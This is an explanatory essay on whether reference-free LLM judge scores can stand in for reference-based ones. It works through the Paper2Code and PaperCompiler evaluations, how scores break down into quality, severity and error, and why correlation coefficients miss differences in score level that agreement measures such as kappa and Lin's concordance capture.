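# Can reference-free LLM judgements stand in for reference-based ones? Correlation checks, repeated sampling and score averaging

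## Judges that see a reference answer and judges that do not

A large language model (LLM) judge is a model that a researcher prompts to grade text or code, usually another model's output. A reference-free judge sees only a task and the output to be graded. A reference-based judge also sees a reference, which is an answer, document or code repository that the researcher takes as correct or good.

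LLM judges spread because human grading is slow and expensive, and because older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE only measure how much wording an output shares with a reference. Li, Dong and colleagues note in their survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) that these metrics often miss fluency, coherence and creativity.

A reference answer makes judging easier, but many tasks don't have one. Researchers often argue that reference-free scores are acceptable for these tasks because they correlate with reference-based scores where references exist. They also run the judge several times on each output and average the scores to reduce noise. Whether this is good enough depends on what the scores are used for and what kinds of error they contain.

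### What goes in and what comes out

Li and colleagues describe a judge as a function:

(result, explanation, feedback) = E(type, criteria, item, references)

An LLM judge is given an item, which is the output under evaluation, along with criteria and an evaluation type. The criteria specify what to look for, and the type determines whether the judge grades one output, compares two, or ranks a longer list. References are optional. The judge returns a result, which is the part researchers analyse, an explanation of that result, and feedback that suggests improvements.

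Judges usually give a score on a scale, a verdict of correct or incorrect, or a pairwise choice of the better of two outputs. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), for example, has judges score truthfulness from 1, for a clear falsehood or misconception, to 5, for a fully truthful answer. Two scores can always be turned into a preference, but Li and colleagues warn that a judge may give one output a 5 and another a 4, then fail to prefer the 5 when it compares them directly.

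### One question under both protocols

For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) worked with financial professionals who wrote 160 questions, each with a full solution. In one, a business leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start, $9,000 on 31 March 2024 and $9,000 on 31 March 2025. The task is to work out how the lease affects the business's accounts for the year ended 31 December 2023 under IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases.

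The worked solution spreads the total cost evenly over the lease, a simplified treatment that IFRS 16 permits for low-value items. The payments add up to $21,000, or $10,500 a year. The lease ran for nine months of 2023, so the expense for that year is $10,500 × 9/12 = $7,875. The business has paid only $3,000 of this, so it records the other $4,875 as an accrued expense.

Now suppose a model answers that the expense is $3,000, because that is what the business paid in 2023.

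Under the reference-based protocol, the judge reads the question, the worked solution and the model's answer. Krumdick and colleagues tell it that the reference is always correct and instruct it to start by comparing the two answers. The judge then has the easy task of checking whether $3,000 matches $7,875.

Under the reference-free protocol, the judge reads the same question and answer with no reference to compare against, and is told to identify any mistakes and give a verdict. To reach the right verdict, it has to recall the low-value rule, recognise that telephones fall under it, spread the cost over time and count the months. A model that would have answered $3,000 itself will probably mark the answer correct.

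Withholding the reference changes the judge's task from comparing answers to something much closer to solving the question. Krumdick and colleagues measured how much worse judges do without the reference on expert finance questions like this one. Using a reference also carries a risk. IFRS 16 permits but does not require the simplified treatment, so an answer that used the standard's general method might be defensible accounting and still disagree with the reference solution.

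### References, sources and rubrics

A judge may also see a source, which is the material the task is about, or a rubric, which states the criteria. Both are easy to confuse with a reference. If a judge grades summaries of news articles, the article is the source, "Rate factual consistency from 1 to 5" is a rubric, and a skilled editor's summary of the same article is a reference.

A judge that sees a source and a rubric is still reference-free. The judges in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), for example, see the source, one output and a list of yes-or-no checks. Sources and references also support different judgements. As *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) points out, a reference summary shows the judge one acceptable summary but not what the article said. If an output mentions a detail that the reference leaves out, the judge needs the article to check whether the detail is true.

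Researchers use the term "reference" loosely. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counts reference answers, expert-written reports and "task-specific evidence" as reference information, so its reference-based setting can include source material.

A subtler problem is that a rubric can contain the answer. The practitioner's guide *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* describes a "pyramid" method for summaries, which extracts individual facts from a reference summary and then asks the judge whether each one appears in the output. The judge never sees the reference itself, but it gets most of the same information. A rubric for the lease question that read "states an expense of $7,875" would also give the judge the answer. Results from such a judge are weak evidence about judges that have only general criteria,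 even if the study calls both "reference-free".

### Why references are often missing

The most obvious reason to use a judge without reference answers is that references take experts a long time to produce. Each question and solution in *No Free Labels* took about an hour to create, clean and verify, so finance professionals spent roughly 160 hours on them before anyone graded a model output.

Other tasks have many good answers. A judge that compared every travel blog post about Hawaii with one reference post would penalise most of them for being different. Chen and colleagues run their judges with references on deep research, scientific surveys and several other kinds of long document, but do not report a setting with references for creative writing.

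Sometimes a reference exists but is unavailable. This happens in Paper2Code, a project that generates code repositories from machine-learning papers, whenever a paper's authors have not released their code.

Production traffic, the requests that a deployed system receives from users, arrives without reference answers. In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) study voice agents that call software tools on a customer's behalf. Their benchmarks come with gold labels (verdicts or answers that a study treats as the truth), but they test reference-free judges because production data often lacks such labels.

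Tasks without references tend to be newer, more open-ended or more laborious to solve than tasks with them. Anyone who validates a reference-free judge on tasks that have references is assuming that the result carries over despite these differences.

### What a score is made of

It helps to write a judge's score as a sum:

score = quality + severity + repeatable error + sampling noise

*Quality* is what the score is meant to measure, on the scale the judge uses. *Severity* is a judge's constant tendency to score every output higher (lenient) or lower (strict) than another judge does. *Repeatable error* is a mistake about a particular output or kind of output that the judge makes every time. *Sampling noise* is the variation between runs of the same prompt, which arises because language models usually pick their words partly at random.

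Suppose the $3,000 answer deserves a 2 out of 5. The judge scores answers half a point too high in general, and it also confuses cash paid with expense, which adds a full point to this answer on every run. If noise adds half a point on one run, the score is 2 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 4. If noise subtracts half a point on the next run, the score is 3. The average is 3.5. Averaging makes the score vary less than single runs do, but it is still 1.5 points too high.

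Removing the reference answer can change how harshly a model scores answers and the errors it repeats when it scores the same answer again, just as switching to a different judge can.

How large are these parts in practice? Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM judges score 977 Portuguese student essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The variance in the scores divides up as follows:

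| Source of variance | Share of total | Nearest part of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | 56.7% | Quality, plus any error that all 12 judges share |
| Essay prompt | 3.5% | Differences between the set topics |
| Judge | 16.7% | Severity |
| Judge by prompt | 1.0% | Repeatable error on a topic |
| Judge by essay | 14.3% | Repeatable error on an essay |
| Repeated scoring | 7.8% | Sampling noise |

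On the same essays, the most lenient and strictest judges were 219 points apart on average. Sampling noise was a small part of the total.

The variation between runs isn't always small. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated each scoring 50 times and found that 44.7% of the variance lay between runs on the same question. The results of *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, are closer to Sunkavalli's. The typical spread between three judges on one output was two to four times the spread between repeated runs of a single judge. The spread between judges includes both differences in severity and repeatable error.

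If all 12 judges overrate the same essay, the analysis can't separate their mistake from real quality and counts it in the essay row. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) state this limit for their own model of scores in *CyclicJudge*. They measure each judge's offset from the panel average, so any bias the whole panel shares stays in that average, and quality is the only term in the model that can't be determined from judges' scores alone.

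### Four meanings of "stand in"

A researcher who writes that a reference-free score can stand in for a reference-based one might mean any of four things:

- (a) It ranks systems the same way. This is what a leaderboard needs.
- (b) It ranks different outputs for the same task the same way.
- (c) It reports the same level, such as the same average score or pass rate.
- (d) People can safely use it to select outputs or to train a model.

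The letters keep these meanings throughout. An invented example shows how much the two kinds of score can differ. Two systems, A and B, each attempt two tasks, and a judge scores every output from 1 to 5, once with the reference and once without it.

| | A, task 1 | A, task 2 | B, task 1 | B, task 2 | Mean for A | Mean for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reference | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
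| Without reference | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

System A ranks first with or without the reference, so the reference-free score can replace the reference-based one under (a). It fails under (b) because the two outputs for task 2 swap order. It also fails under (c) because, if 3 is a pass, half the outputs pass with the reference and all of them pass without it. It does worst under (d), because someone who used it to choose the best output for task 2 would pick system B's, which got the lowest score in the table when the judge could see the reference.

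Published work differs in which of these senses it tests, often with little comment. Zhu and colleagues test sense (a) by checking whether cheaper ways of assigning judges recover a leaderboard. Chen and colleagues compute agreement within each query and then average over queries, so they test sense (b) for most of their tasks. Sense (c) matters wherever there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600 in Sunkavalli's data, 56% of all the essays passed on the human scores but failed with one strict judge.

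Sense (d) is probably the most demanding. Picking the highest-scoring output out of many also selects for outputs that the judge overrates, and training pushes a model toward whatever the judge rewards, including its mistakes. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) cites Landesberg's finding that a judge's overall agreement with humans can mispredict how well it selects the best of several outputs.

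### Three standards of comparison

To claim that a judge is good, we also need something to compare it with. The three candidates correspond roughly to the model-based, human and code-based graders that Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes.

*Another judge* is the cheapest standard. A correlation between reference-free and reference-based scores uses it, since both sets of scores come from LLMs. The risk is circularity. Chen and colleagues raise this problem with Longform RewardBench, a benchmark for long outputs that appeared at about the same time as theirs, because most of its gold labels came from an LLM judge.

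Human experts are the usual fallback when correctness matters, but they cost more and don't always agree. *No Free Labels* collected three annotations for each model answer, and all three had the same definite verdict for only 54% of answers. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% without a usable consensus. Their annotators also saw the reference solution and were told to grade as if it were correct. That is reasonable for questions with one right answer, but it means the experts were also following a reference-based protocol.

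*Computed truth* comes from a procedure that requires no judgement, such as a suite of tests for code. Zhu obtained it for written answers by assembling 210 of them from known parts, so it was already known which points each answer contained. Few real tasks allow such a procedure, and Anthropic warns that code-based graders can fail valid solutions that take a form the grader's author did not expect.

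## A published correlation check, step by step

In *Paper2Code*, Seo, Baek and colleagues (2025) use a correlation to argue that a reference-free judge can stand in for a reference-based one. They also had human experts rank some of the outputs and reported average scores under both protocols, so readers can test the argument against the paper's own results.

PaperCoder is a system of LLM agents that reads a machine-learning paper and writes a code repository to implement it. It plans the repository, works out what each file has to do, then writes the files in order. Few papers come with code that could serve as a reference. Seo and colleagues looked for GitHub links in the abstracts of papers accepted in 2024 at three large machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and found them in only about a fifth.

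### The papers, the repositories and the judge

The benchmark, Paper2CodeBench, has 90 papers, 30 from each conference. All have released code, because the reference-based protocol needs it. Seo and colleagues kept only repositories under 70,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), so that a judge could read a whole repository. They then had GPT-4o score these repositories and kept the top 30 from each conference. The references are therefore fairly short, and an LLM judge had already rated them highly.

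Five methods wrote code for these papers: PaperCoder, two existing multi-agent systems for software development (ChatDev and MetaGPT), and two simple baselines that prompt a model for the whole repository. One baseline gives the model the full paper ("Paper"), and the other gives it only the abstract ("Abstract"). The default judge is o3-mini-high (OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini set to high effort), which also writes PaperCoder's code by default.

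The two protocols use very similar prompts. Both ask for a single score for correctness from 1 to 5, but they differ in what the judge sees and in how they describe the top of the scale:

| | Reference-based | Reference-free |
|---|---|---|
| The judge sees | The paper, the authors' repository and the generated repository | The paper and the generated repository |
| A score of 5 means | All key components are accurate and match the quality of the authors' repository | All key components are accurate, with no logical errors |
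| A score of 4 means | Minor inaccuracies or deviations from the authors' repository | Minor inaccuracies that do not significantly affect correctness |

The judge first identifies the parts of the paper that an implementation needs. It then lists the errors and omissions in the generated code, giving each one a critique and a grade of high, medium or low. A missing main algorithm is high, a badly structured training loop is medium, and a different random seed is low. (The prompts call this grade a "severity level", which is unrelated to the severity of a judge.) Finally, the judge gives a whole-number score from 1 to 5. No formula converts the list into the score, so two runs that find the same faults can give different scores.

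Seo and colleagues run the judge several times, typically eight, on each repository and average the scores. For example, six 5s and two 4s give 4.75.

If an author's repository is still too long to fit in the prompt with everything else, a model selects the most relevant files, and the judge compares the generated code with those files only. The appendix names GPT-4o as the "evaluation model" when describing this step, although the main text gives o3-mini-high as the default judge. GPT-4o probably only selects the files, but the wording leaves some doubt about which model produced the reference-based scores.

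### A correlation of 0.79

Seo and colleagues plotted the reference-free score against the reference-based one to find out whether the first is "a reliable proxy" for the second. They report a Pearson correlation of r = 0.79, where 1 would mean the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 would mean no linear relationship. They conclude that the reference-free score can work as a standalone measure of code quality.

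It is unclear which type of correlation this result is. The text describes a *rank* correlation, which compares only the order of the scores, but reports Pearson's r, which uses the scores themselves. The two can differ noticeably when many scores bunch near the top of a scale.

It is also unclear which repositories the figure includes. Seo and colleagues say they used "all samples from Paper2CodeBench", but they don't give the number of points in the text or in the appendices on methods and additional results. The figure would have 450 points if it covers all five methods on 90 papers, and 90 if it covers only PaperCoder. The more natural reading is that it covers all five, so r would mix differences between methods with differences between papers. Author-released repositories can't be included because they have no reference-based score. The paper reports no confidence interval for r.

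The average scores of whole methods agree much more closely than 0.79 suggests. These are the averages for the 30 ICML papers:

| Method | With reference | Without reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 2.43 | 3.01 | 0.58 |
| MetaGPT | 2.75 | 3.63 | 0.88 |
| ChatDev | 2.97 | 4.12 | 1.15 |
| Paper | 3.28 | 4.30 | 1.02 |
| PaperCoder | 3.72 | 4.73 | 1.01 |
| Authors' own code | – | 4.80 | – |

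Both protocols rank the five methods in the same order, and the Pearson correlation between the two columns of averages is 0.97. The reference-free score can stand in for the reference-based one, in sense (a), on a leaderboard of methods this far apart.

### The argument in premises

The reasoning from r = 0.79 to a standalone metric has three premises:

1. The reference-based score is a good standard of code quality.
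2. The reference-free score correlates strongly with the reference-based score.
3. A score that correlates strongly with a good standard can serve alone.

The 0.79 correlation supports only premise 2. When one model runs both protocols, it is quite possible for it to make the same mistake with and without the reference, which would also raise the correlation.

Evidence for premise 1 comes from human judgements. Seo and colleagues asked first authors to rank generated repositories for their own papers, without telling them which method had produced each one. Each author saw ten repositories in three groups. One group compared PaperCoder running on different models, another compared PaperCoder with the two baselines, and the third compared it with ChatDev and MetaGPT. With o3-mini-high as the judge, the rank correlation with the human judgements was 0.78 for the reference-based score and 0.73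 for the reference-free score. With GPT-4o as the judge, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.71.

Another experiment supports premise 1. Seo and colleagues deleted the methodology section from 30 papers and ran PaperCoder again. Code written without a description of the method should be worse, and the average reference-based score did fall, from 4.26 to 3.75. They report only reference-based scores for this experiment, so it doesn't show whether reference-free scores would have fallen too.

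Premises 1 and 2 do not guarantee much on their own, because correlation doesn't carry over from one pair of scores to the next. If human judgements correlate at *a* with the reference-based score, and the reference-based score correlates at *b* with the reference-free score, then the correlation between human judgements and the reference-free score can be as low as

*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

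With *a* = 0.78 and *b* = 0.79, this comes to 0.62 − 0.38, or about 0.23. The formula assumes that all the correlations are of the same kind and cover the same repositories, which isn't the case here, so 0.23 is only an illustration. But it shows why 0.73 is the most valuable of the three numbers, since it compares the reference-free score directly with expert judgement. If Seo and colleagues had reported only the 0.73, their case for the reference-free judge would be nearly as strong.

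*PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning research, takes this direct route. Its creators compared LLM judges with gold labels from human experts. Their best judge, also built on o3-mini-high, reached an F1 score of 0.83. (F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true positives that it finds.)

Even the 0.73 correlation is limited evidence, because the rankings cover only a couple of dozen papers and compare repositories within small groups in which one is usually much better than the others. PaperCoder's average rank against ChatDev and MetaGPT was 1.13 from the human authors and 1.04 from both kinds of judge, so all three nearly always put it first. They disagreed about the other two. The human authors gave ChatDev and MetaGPT the same average rank, 2.43, while the reference-based judge preferred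 MetaGPT (2.38, against 2.58 for ChatDev) and the reference-free judge preferred ChatDev (2.23, against 2.46 for MetaGPT). A judge that could spot PaperCoder's output and guessed the rest would still achieve a respectable rank correlation.

Premise 3 is the weakest of the three, and no number in the paper supports it. Even when the correlation is high, the scores can be a full point too high, and they can often be wrong about which of two similar repositories is better.

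The premise also has to hold for papers without released code, but all 90 papers in the benchmark have code, and a model picked them because it rated that code highly. Authors who release good code may also write clearer papers, which would make their methods easier for a judge to check from the paper alone.

Seo and colleagues did address the concern that o3-mini-high might favour code from its own model family. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, score 30 randomly chosen papers, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with those of o3-mini-high. This makes it less likely that the results depend on one model family's biases, but it has no bearing on premise 3.

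### The finding of parity with human code

Seo and colleagues found that PaperCoder's repositories score about as high as those written by the papers' own authors. When scored without a reference, PaperCoder's repositories average 4.73 on ICLR papers, 4.73 on ICML papers and 4.77 on NeurIPS papers, while the authors' repositories average 4.84, 4.80 and 4.83. None of the differences, which range from 0.06 to 0.11, is statistically significant.

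This result appears only on the reference-free scale. With the reference, PaperCoder averages 3.68, 3.72 and 3.83, between the prompt's descriptions of "fair" and "good". The authors' code has no reference-based score because the judge would have to compare it with itself. In that comparison, a judge that followed the prompt would presumably give the code a 5, more than a point above PaperCoder.

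This difference may arise because the reference-based judge is too strict, since it can mark down reasonable choices merely because they differ from the authors', or because the reference-free judge misses real omissions. The sizes of the repositories are consistent with omissions. The authors' code averages 28 files and 122 functions, while PaperCoder's averages 7 files and 35 functions. But research repositories often contain material that nobody needs to reproduce the paper, so size alone can't settle the question.

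The reference-free scores are also close to the maximum of 5. An average of 4.80 requires at least 80% of the individual scores to be 5s, and PaperCoder's average of 4.73 requires at least 73%. When a judge gives most repositories full marks, it can hardly record that one is better than another. The lack of a significant gap might mean that the two kinds of code are equally good, or just that the scale can't show a difference.

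Subtracting a fixed amount from the reference-free scores would not fix the problem, because the difference between the protocols varies. On the ICML papers it runs from 0.58 for Abstract to 1.15 for ChatDev. It varies even more when PaperCoder runs on weaker models. With DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a small open model, PaperCoder scores 1.47 with the reference and 1.62 without, a difference of 0.15. With o3-mini-high on the same papers, the scores are 3.66 and 4.55, a difference of 0.89. The two judges give bad code about the same score, but the reference-free scores become much more inflated as the code improves.

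The level of the reference-based score isn't completely stable either. In the experiment with deleted methodology sections, PaperCoder averaged 4.26 on the 30 *complete* papers, about half a point above its average on the full 90. That gap is far larger than the choice of 30 papers would normally produce. A different judge model or prompt might explain it. Either way, the score level from either protocol can't be quoted without saying exactly how the judge was set up, so sense (c) fails.

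Running the code tests it without a judge. When Seo and colleagues ran PaperCoder's 90 repositories without any debugging, 4 succeeded. Most of the failures came from missing packages and faulty imports, which are usually quick to repair. In five repositories that they fixed by hand, they changed an average of 0.81% of the lines. One of the five implemented only one of the four quality measures in the evaluation method it was meant to reproduce. The judges' prompts cover fidelity to the paper, not whether the code runs, so these results don't show that the scores are wrong. They do show that a rating "on a par with the authors' code" doesn't mean the code will run.

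### Smaller differences: the ablation

Researchers often use judges to decide which parts of a system are worth keeping. The usual method is an ablation, in which they add or remove one part at a time and watch the score. Seo and colleagues started from the Paper baseline and added PaperCoder's components one by one, using the 30 ICML papers:

| Component added | Change with reference | Change without reference |
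|---|---|---|
| Overall plan | +0.12 | +0.04 |
| Architecture design | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Logic design | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Configuration file | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| Analysis of each file | +0.06 | +0.28 |

The protocols show changes in the same direction for four of the five steps. The sizes also match almost exactly for the two largest reference-based changes, including the surprising drop from architecture design. The exception is the configuration file, but changes of 0.05 or 0.06 could easily be chance when scores vary by about half a point from paper to paper.

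The last step is more troubling, even though both changes are positive. The analysis stage accounts for 0.06 of the total improvement of 0.44 (about a seventh) when the judge has the reference, but 0.28 of 0.43 (nearly two thirds) when it doesn't. This stage makes a separate model call for every file, so a developer trying to cut costs might drop it based on the reference-based scores but would keep it based on the reference-free ones.

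### PaperCompiler under both protocols

*Paper2Code* appeared at ICLR in 2026, and later systems have used its benchmark and judging protocols. In *PaperCompiler*, Liu, Pham and Yoon (2026) present one such system, which turns a paper into explicit requirements, assigns each to a file, and generates code under those constraints. They reran PaperCoder alongside their own system on all 90 papers, with o3-mini-high as the judge.

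PaperCompiler scored higher than PaperCoder under both protocols, averaging 4.78 against 4.56 without the reference and 4.15 against 3.65 with it. When two other systems were added on a sample of ten papers, the two protocols again ranked all the systems in the same order. This further supports sense (a).

The rerun also shows that PaperCompiler's reference-free lead means little. Without the reference, PaperCoder averaged 4.74 across the three conferences in Seo and colleagues' original run and 4.56 in the rerun, which used a different tool to convert the papers to text. That difference of 0.18 is almost as large as PaperCompiler's lead of 0.22. With the reference, PaperCoder's average differed by only 0.10 between the two runs, and PaperCompiler's lead was 0.51.

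Liu and colleagues then tested PaperCompiler on nine papers, removing three of its components in turn. "Reconciliation" checks the details extracted from the paper and turns them into requirements. "Context slicing" gives each file only the requirements relevant to it, and "contracting" writes a specification for each file. Each repository was judged eight times under each protocol.

| Version | With reference | Without reference |
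|---|---|---|
| Complete PaperCompiler | 4.38 | 4.57 |
| No reconciliation | 3.86 | 4.44 |
| No context slicing | 4.11 | 4.72 |
| No contracting | 3.92 | 4.65 |

Reference-based scores for the code fell after every removal, but reference-free scores rose after two of the three. Someone who developed PaperCompiler with only a reference-free judge would have been inclined to drop context slicing and contracting. P2C-Ex, a more detailed reference-free protocol, did not help, since its scores rose after the same two removals.

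The averages hide differences that appear in individual papers. For iTransformer, a forecasting paper, the competing system AutoReproduce put the whole implementation into one file and simplified the data processing and experiments. Its implementation and PaperCoder's both averaged 5.000 without the reference, so every sample from the judge gave them full marks. With the reference, AutoReproduce's scored 3.125 and PaperCoder's scored 3.875. More reference-free samples could not have separated the two, because the judge's scores did not vary.

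The reference-free judge can also mark down flawed code. The method in a paper on Universal Neural Functionals needs one building block for every valid partition of a set of indices. PaperCoder's code kept only the first partition, which removed most of the method. It scored 3.5 without the reference and 2.875 with it, while PaperCompiler's version, which lists all the partitions, scored 4.75 and 4.875 respectively. For another paper, SEABO, PaperCoder's code got full marks under both protocols.

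Liu and colleagues conclude that reference-free judges can give high scores to repositories for looking complete, and they base their analysis of the ablation on the reference-based scores. They may well be right, but the disagreement between the two protocols isn't enough to show which is wrong. The reference-based scores are also the ones that make every part of their system look useful, and the experiment covered only nine papers, with one repository per version.

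The code itself provides better evidence. On the VDC paper, the version without context slicing replaced the model that should process images and text with a constant response, and its reference-based score fell from 4.75 to 3.75. The version without contracting left that model as an unfinished placeholder. Both are serious defects whatever the official repository looks like, so the reference-based judge was right to mark the code down. However, Liu and colleagues chose these examples by hand, and on two of the other eight papers the version without context slicing scored higher than the complete system even when the judge had the reference.

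## What correlation coefficients measure and what they ignore

Seo and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.79. How much this result can support depends on which features of the scores can change the coefficient and which repositories went into the calculation.

### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Call the reference-based scores of *n* outputs x₁ to xₙ and the reference-free scores y₁ to yₙ, with averages x̄ and ȳ. Pearson's r is

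r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²).

The numerator is large when outputs that score far above average on one list also do so on the other. The denominator rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1.

Spearman's ρ (rho) is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of scores. If no two scores on a list are equal, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between an output's two ranks.

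Kendall's τ (tau) works on pairs of outputs. A pair is concordant if both lists put the same output higher and discordant if they disagree. With C concordant and D discordant pairs and no ties, τ is (C − D) divided by the total number of pairs. The usual version for data with ties is

τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + Tₓ)(C + D + Tᵧ)),

where Tₓ counts the pairs that tie only on the x list and Tᵧ those that tie only on the y list.

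Suppose five repositories score 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with the reference and 2, 4, 4, 5, 5 without it. Eight of the ten pairs are concordant, none is discordant, and two are tied in the reference-free scores, so τ_b = 8/√(8 × 10) = 0.89. On the same data, r is 0.90 and ρ is 0.95.

The three coefficients can differ much more than this. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) compares a metric that follows a straight line with a lot of noise to one that orders everything perfectly along a curve. Pearson's r is much higher for the noisy straight line, and Kendall's τ is much higher for the curve. The paper advises reporting both coefficients when linearity and ordering both matter.

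### Ties on a 5-point scale

Judges that give whole-number scores produce many ties. Deutsch and colleagues found that two GPT-based metrics for machine translation gave the same score to both translations of a sentence in between 47% and 70% of pairs. For two metrics that output decimals, this happened in at most 1.3% of pairs.

Pearson's r has no special rule for ties, but the rounding that produces them removes small differences between scores and usually lowers r a little. Spearman's ρ gives tied outputs the average of the ranks they occupy, so two outputs that share the top of a list of five both get 4.5. In τ_b, tied pairs don't count in the numerator, but pairs tied on only one list still count in the denominator. A tie from the reference-free judge therefore pulls τ_b toward zero if the reference-based judge separates the two outputs.

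None of the three coefficients rewards a judge for giving equally good outputs the same score. Deutsch and colleagues illustrate this with six translations that humans score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1, which reproduces every tie but swaps the top two. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which ranks the four equal translations. Their τ_b values are almost identical, at 0.78 and 0.77, though the first metric gets 14 of the 15 pairs right and the second only 9. Deutsch and colleagues propose reporting this share of correct pairs, ties included.

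If a judge gives every output in a group the same score, all three coefficients are undefined because the formulas divide by zero. Researchers who average correlations over groups usually leave such groups out, which can inflate the judge's average. Deutsch and colleagues sorted one metric's decimal scores into a few wide buckets, and its average τ_b rose sharply because groups whose scores had all become identical were excluded. A reference-free judge that gave full marks to every repository for a difficult paper would benefit in the same way.

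Averaging several scores breaks ties, since eight whole-number scores from 1 to 5 have 33 possible averages. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, tested GPT-4 Turbo as a judge on 30 sets of human ratings. On a 1–5 scale, its tie ratio was 0.45 with single scores and 0.18 with averages of ten. Among outputs from the same system, its average correlation with human ratings rose only from 0.31 to 0.36, so the extra distinctions added only a little information.

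### Perfect correlation, different verdicts

Suppose four outputs score 1, 2, 3 and 4 with the reference, and 4.0, 4.3, 4.6 and 4.9 without it. The points lie on the line y = 3.7 + 0.3x, so r, ρ and τ are all 1. With a pass mark of 4, the reference-based judge passes one output and the reference-free judge passes all four.

This happens because Pearson's formula subtracts each list's average and divides by its spread. If a judge adds two points to every score, or squeezes all its scores into the top of the scale, r stays the same. Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ depend only on order, so they don't change either. A correlation can therefore be evidence that two judges rank outputs alike, as senses (a) and (b) require, but not that they score at the same level (sense (c)).

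Other statistics measure agreement on the scores themselves. Cohen's kappa (κ) applies to categories such as pass and fail. If Pₒ is the share of outputs on which two judges agree and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category, then

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

In the example, the judges agree on one output in four. One judge passes a quarter of the outputs and the other passes all of them, so chance agreement is also 25% and kappa is 0.

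Lin's concordance coefficient applies to numerical scores. It measures how close the points lie to the line y = x, on which both judges give the same score:

ρ_c = 2rσₓσᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + (x̄ − ȳ)²),

where σₓ and σᵧ are the standard deviations. A difference between the averages makes the denominator larger and the coefficient smaller.

Bland–Altman limits are the average difference between the two scores, plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences, expressed in the units of the scale. If the differences are roughly normal, about 95% of them fall between these limits.

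| Measure | Value for the four outputs | Does it change if one judge adds a constant? |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ, Kendall's τ | 1 | No |
| Cohen's kappa at a pass mark of 4 | 0 | Yes, if outputs cross the mark |
| Lin's concordance | 0.15 | Yes |
| Bland–Altman limits | 0.18 to 3.72 points | Yes |

Four outputs are far too few to give reliable limits, but the calculation shows what such limits add. The reference-free scores are 1.95 points higher on average, and the difference shrinks from 3.0 points on the worst output to 0.9 on the best. In Paper2Code, the reference-free scores tended to be lower than the reference-based ones, and the difference grew as the code improved.

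Some researchers already choose measures of agreement over correlation. *Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias* (Sami, Sumit et al., 2026) compares its LLM judges using Lin's concordance instead of Pearson's r, because r ignores whether one judge scores higher than another overall. It reports a concordance of 0.861. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz et al., 2025) tested 54 LLM judges that, like the human annotators, compared answers with a reference answer. Thirty-six judges reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, but by kappa only 27 of these also matched individual humans about as closely as the humans matched each other. The paper gives the example of a judge that scores 0.3 too low on a scale from 0 to 1, which could have an r of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45.

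Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all outputs get the same verdict. Suppose two judges each fail 3 of 100 repositories but never the same one. They agree on 94, but chance agreement is slightly above 94%, so kappa is −0.03. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories (2026)* reports raw percentage agreement alongside kappa for this reason. The low kappa in this example is still informative, because the two judges never agree on a failure.

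Agreement measures don't show why judges disagree. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory (2026)* compared LLM judges with human raters using Pearson's r, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, the last two of which correct for chance agreement. The three measures showed broadly similar patterns and gave little insight into the source of the disagreement. A low kappa might mean that one judge is consistently stricter or that it makes scattered mistakes. The average and spread of the score differences distinguish these cases.

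### Twelve essay judges with similar correlations

The essay study by Sunkavalli, from August 2026, shows how large a difference in severity a correlation can hide. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, which means fixing the hypotheses and the rules of analysis before collecting the data. The Portuguese essays were practice answers for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The 12 judges' correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, even though their average scores were up to 219 points apart on the 1,000-point scale. Five of the judges illustrate the pattern:

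| Judge | Correlation with human scores | Average difference from human scores | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | +30 | 183 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 0.50 | −23 | 165 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.51 | −56 | 170 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | −189 | 243 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.56 | −147 | 216 |

Root-mean-square error measures the typical distance between a judge's score and the human score. Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation, but its typical error was about 50 points larger than Nova 2 Lite's. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, the correlation would rise slightly, but the average essay score would fall by 133 points.

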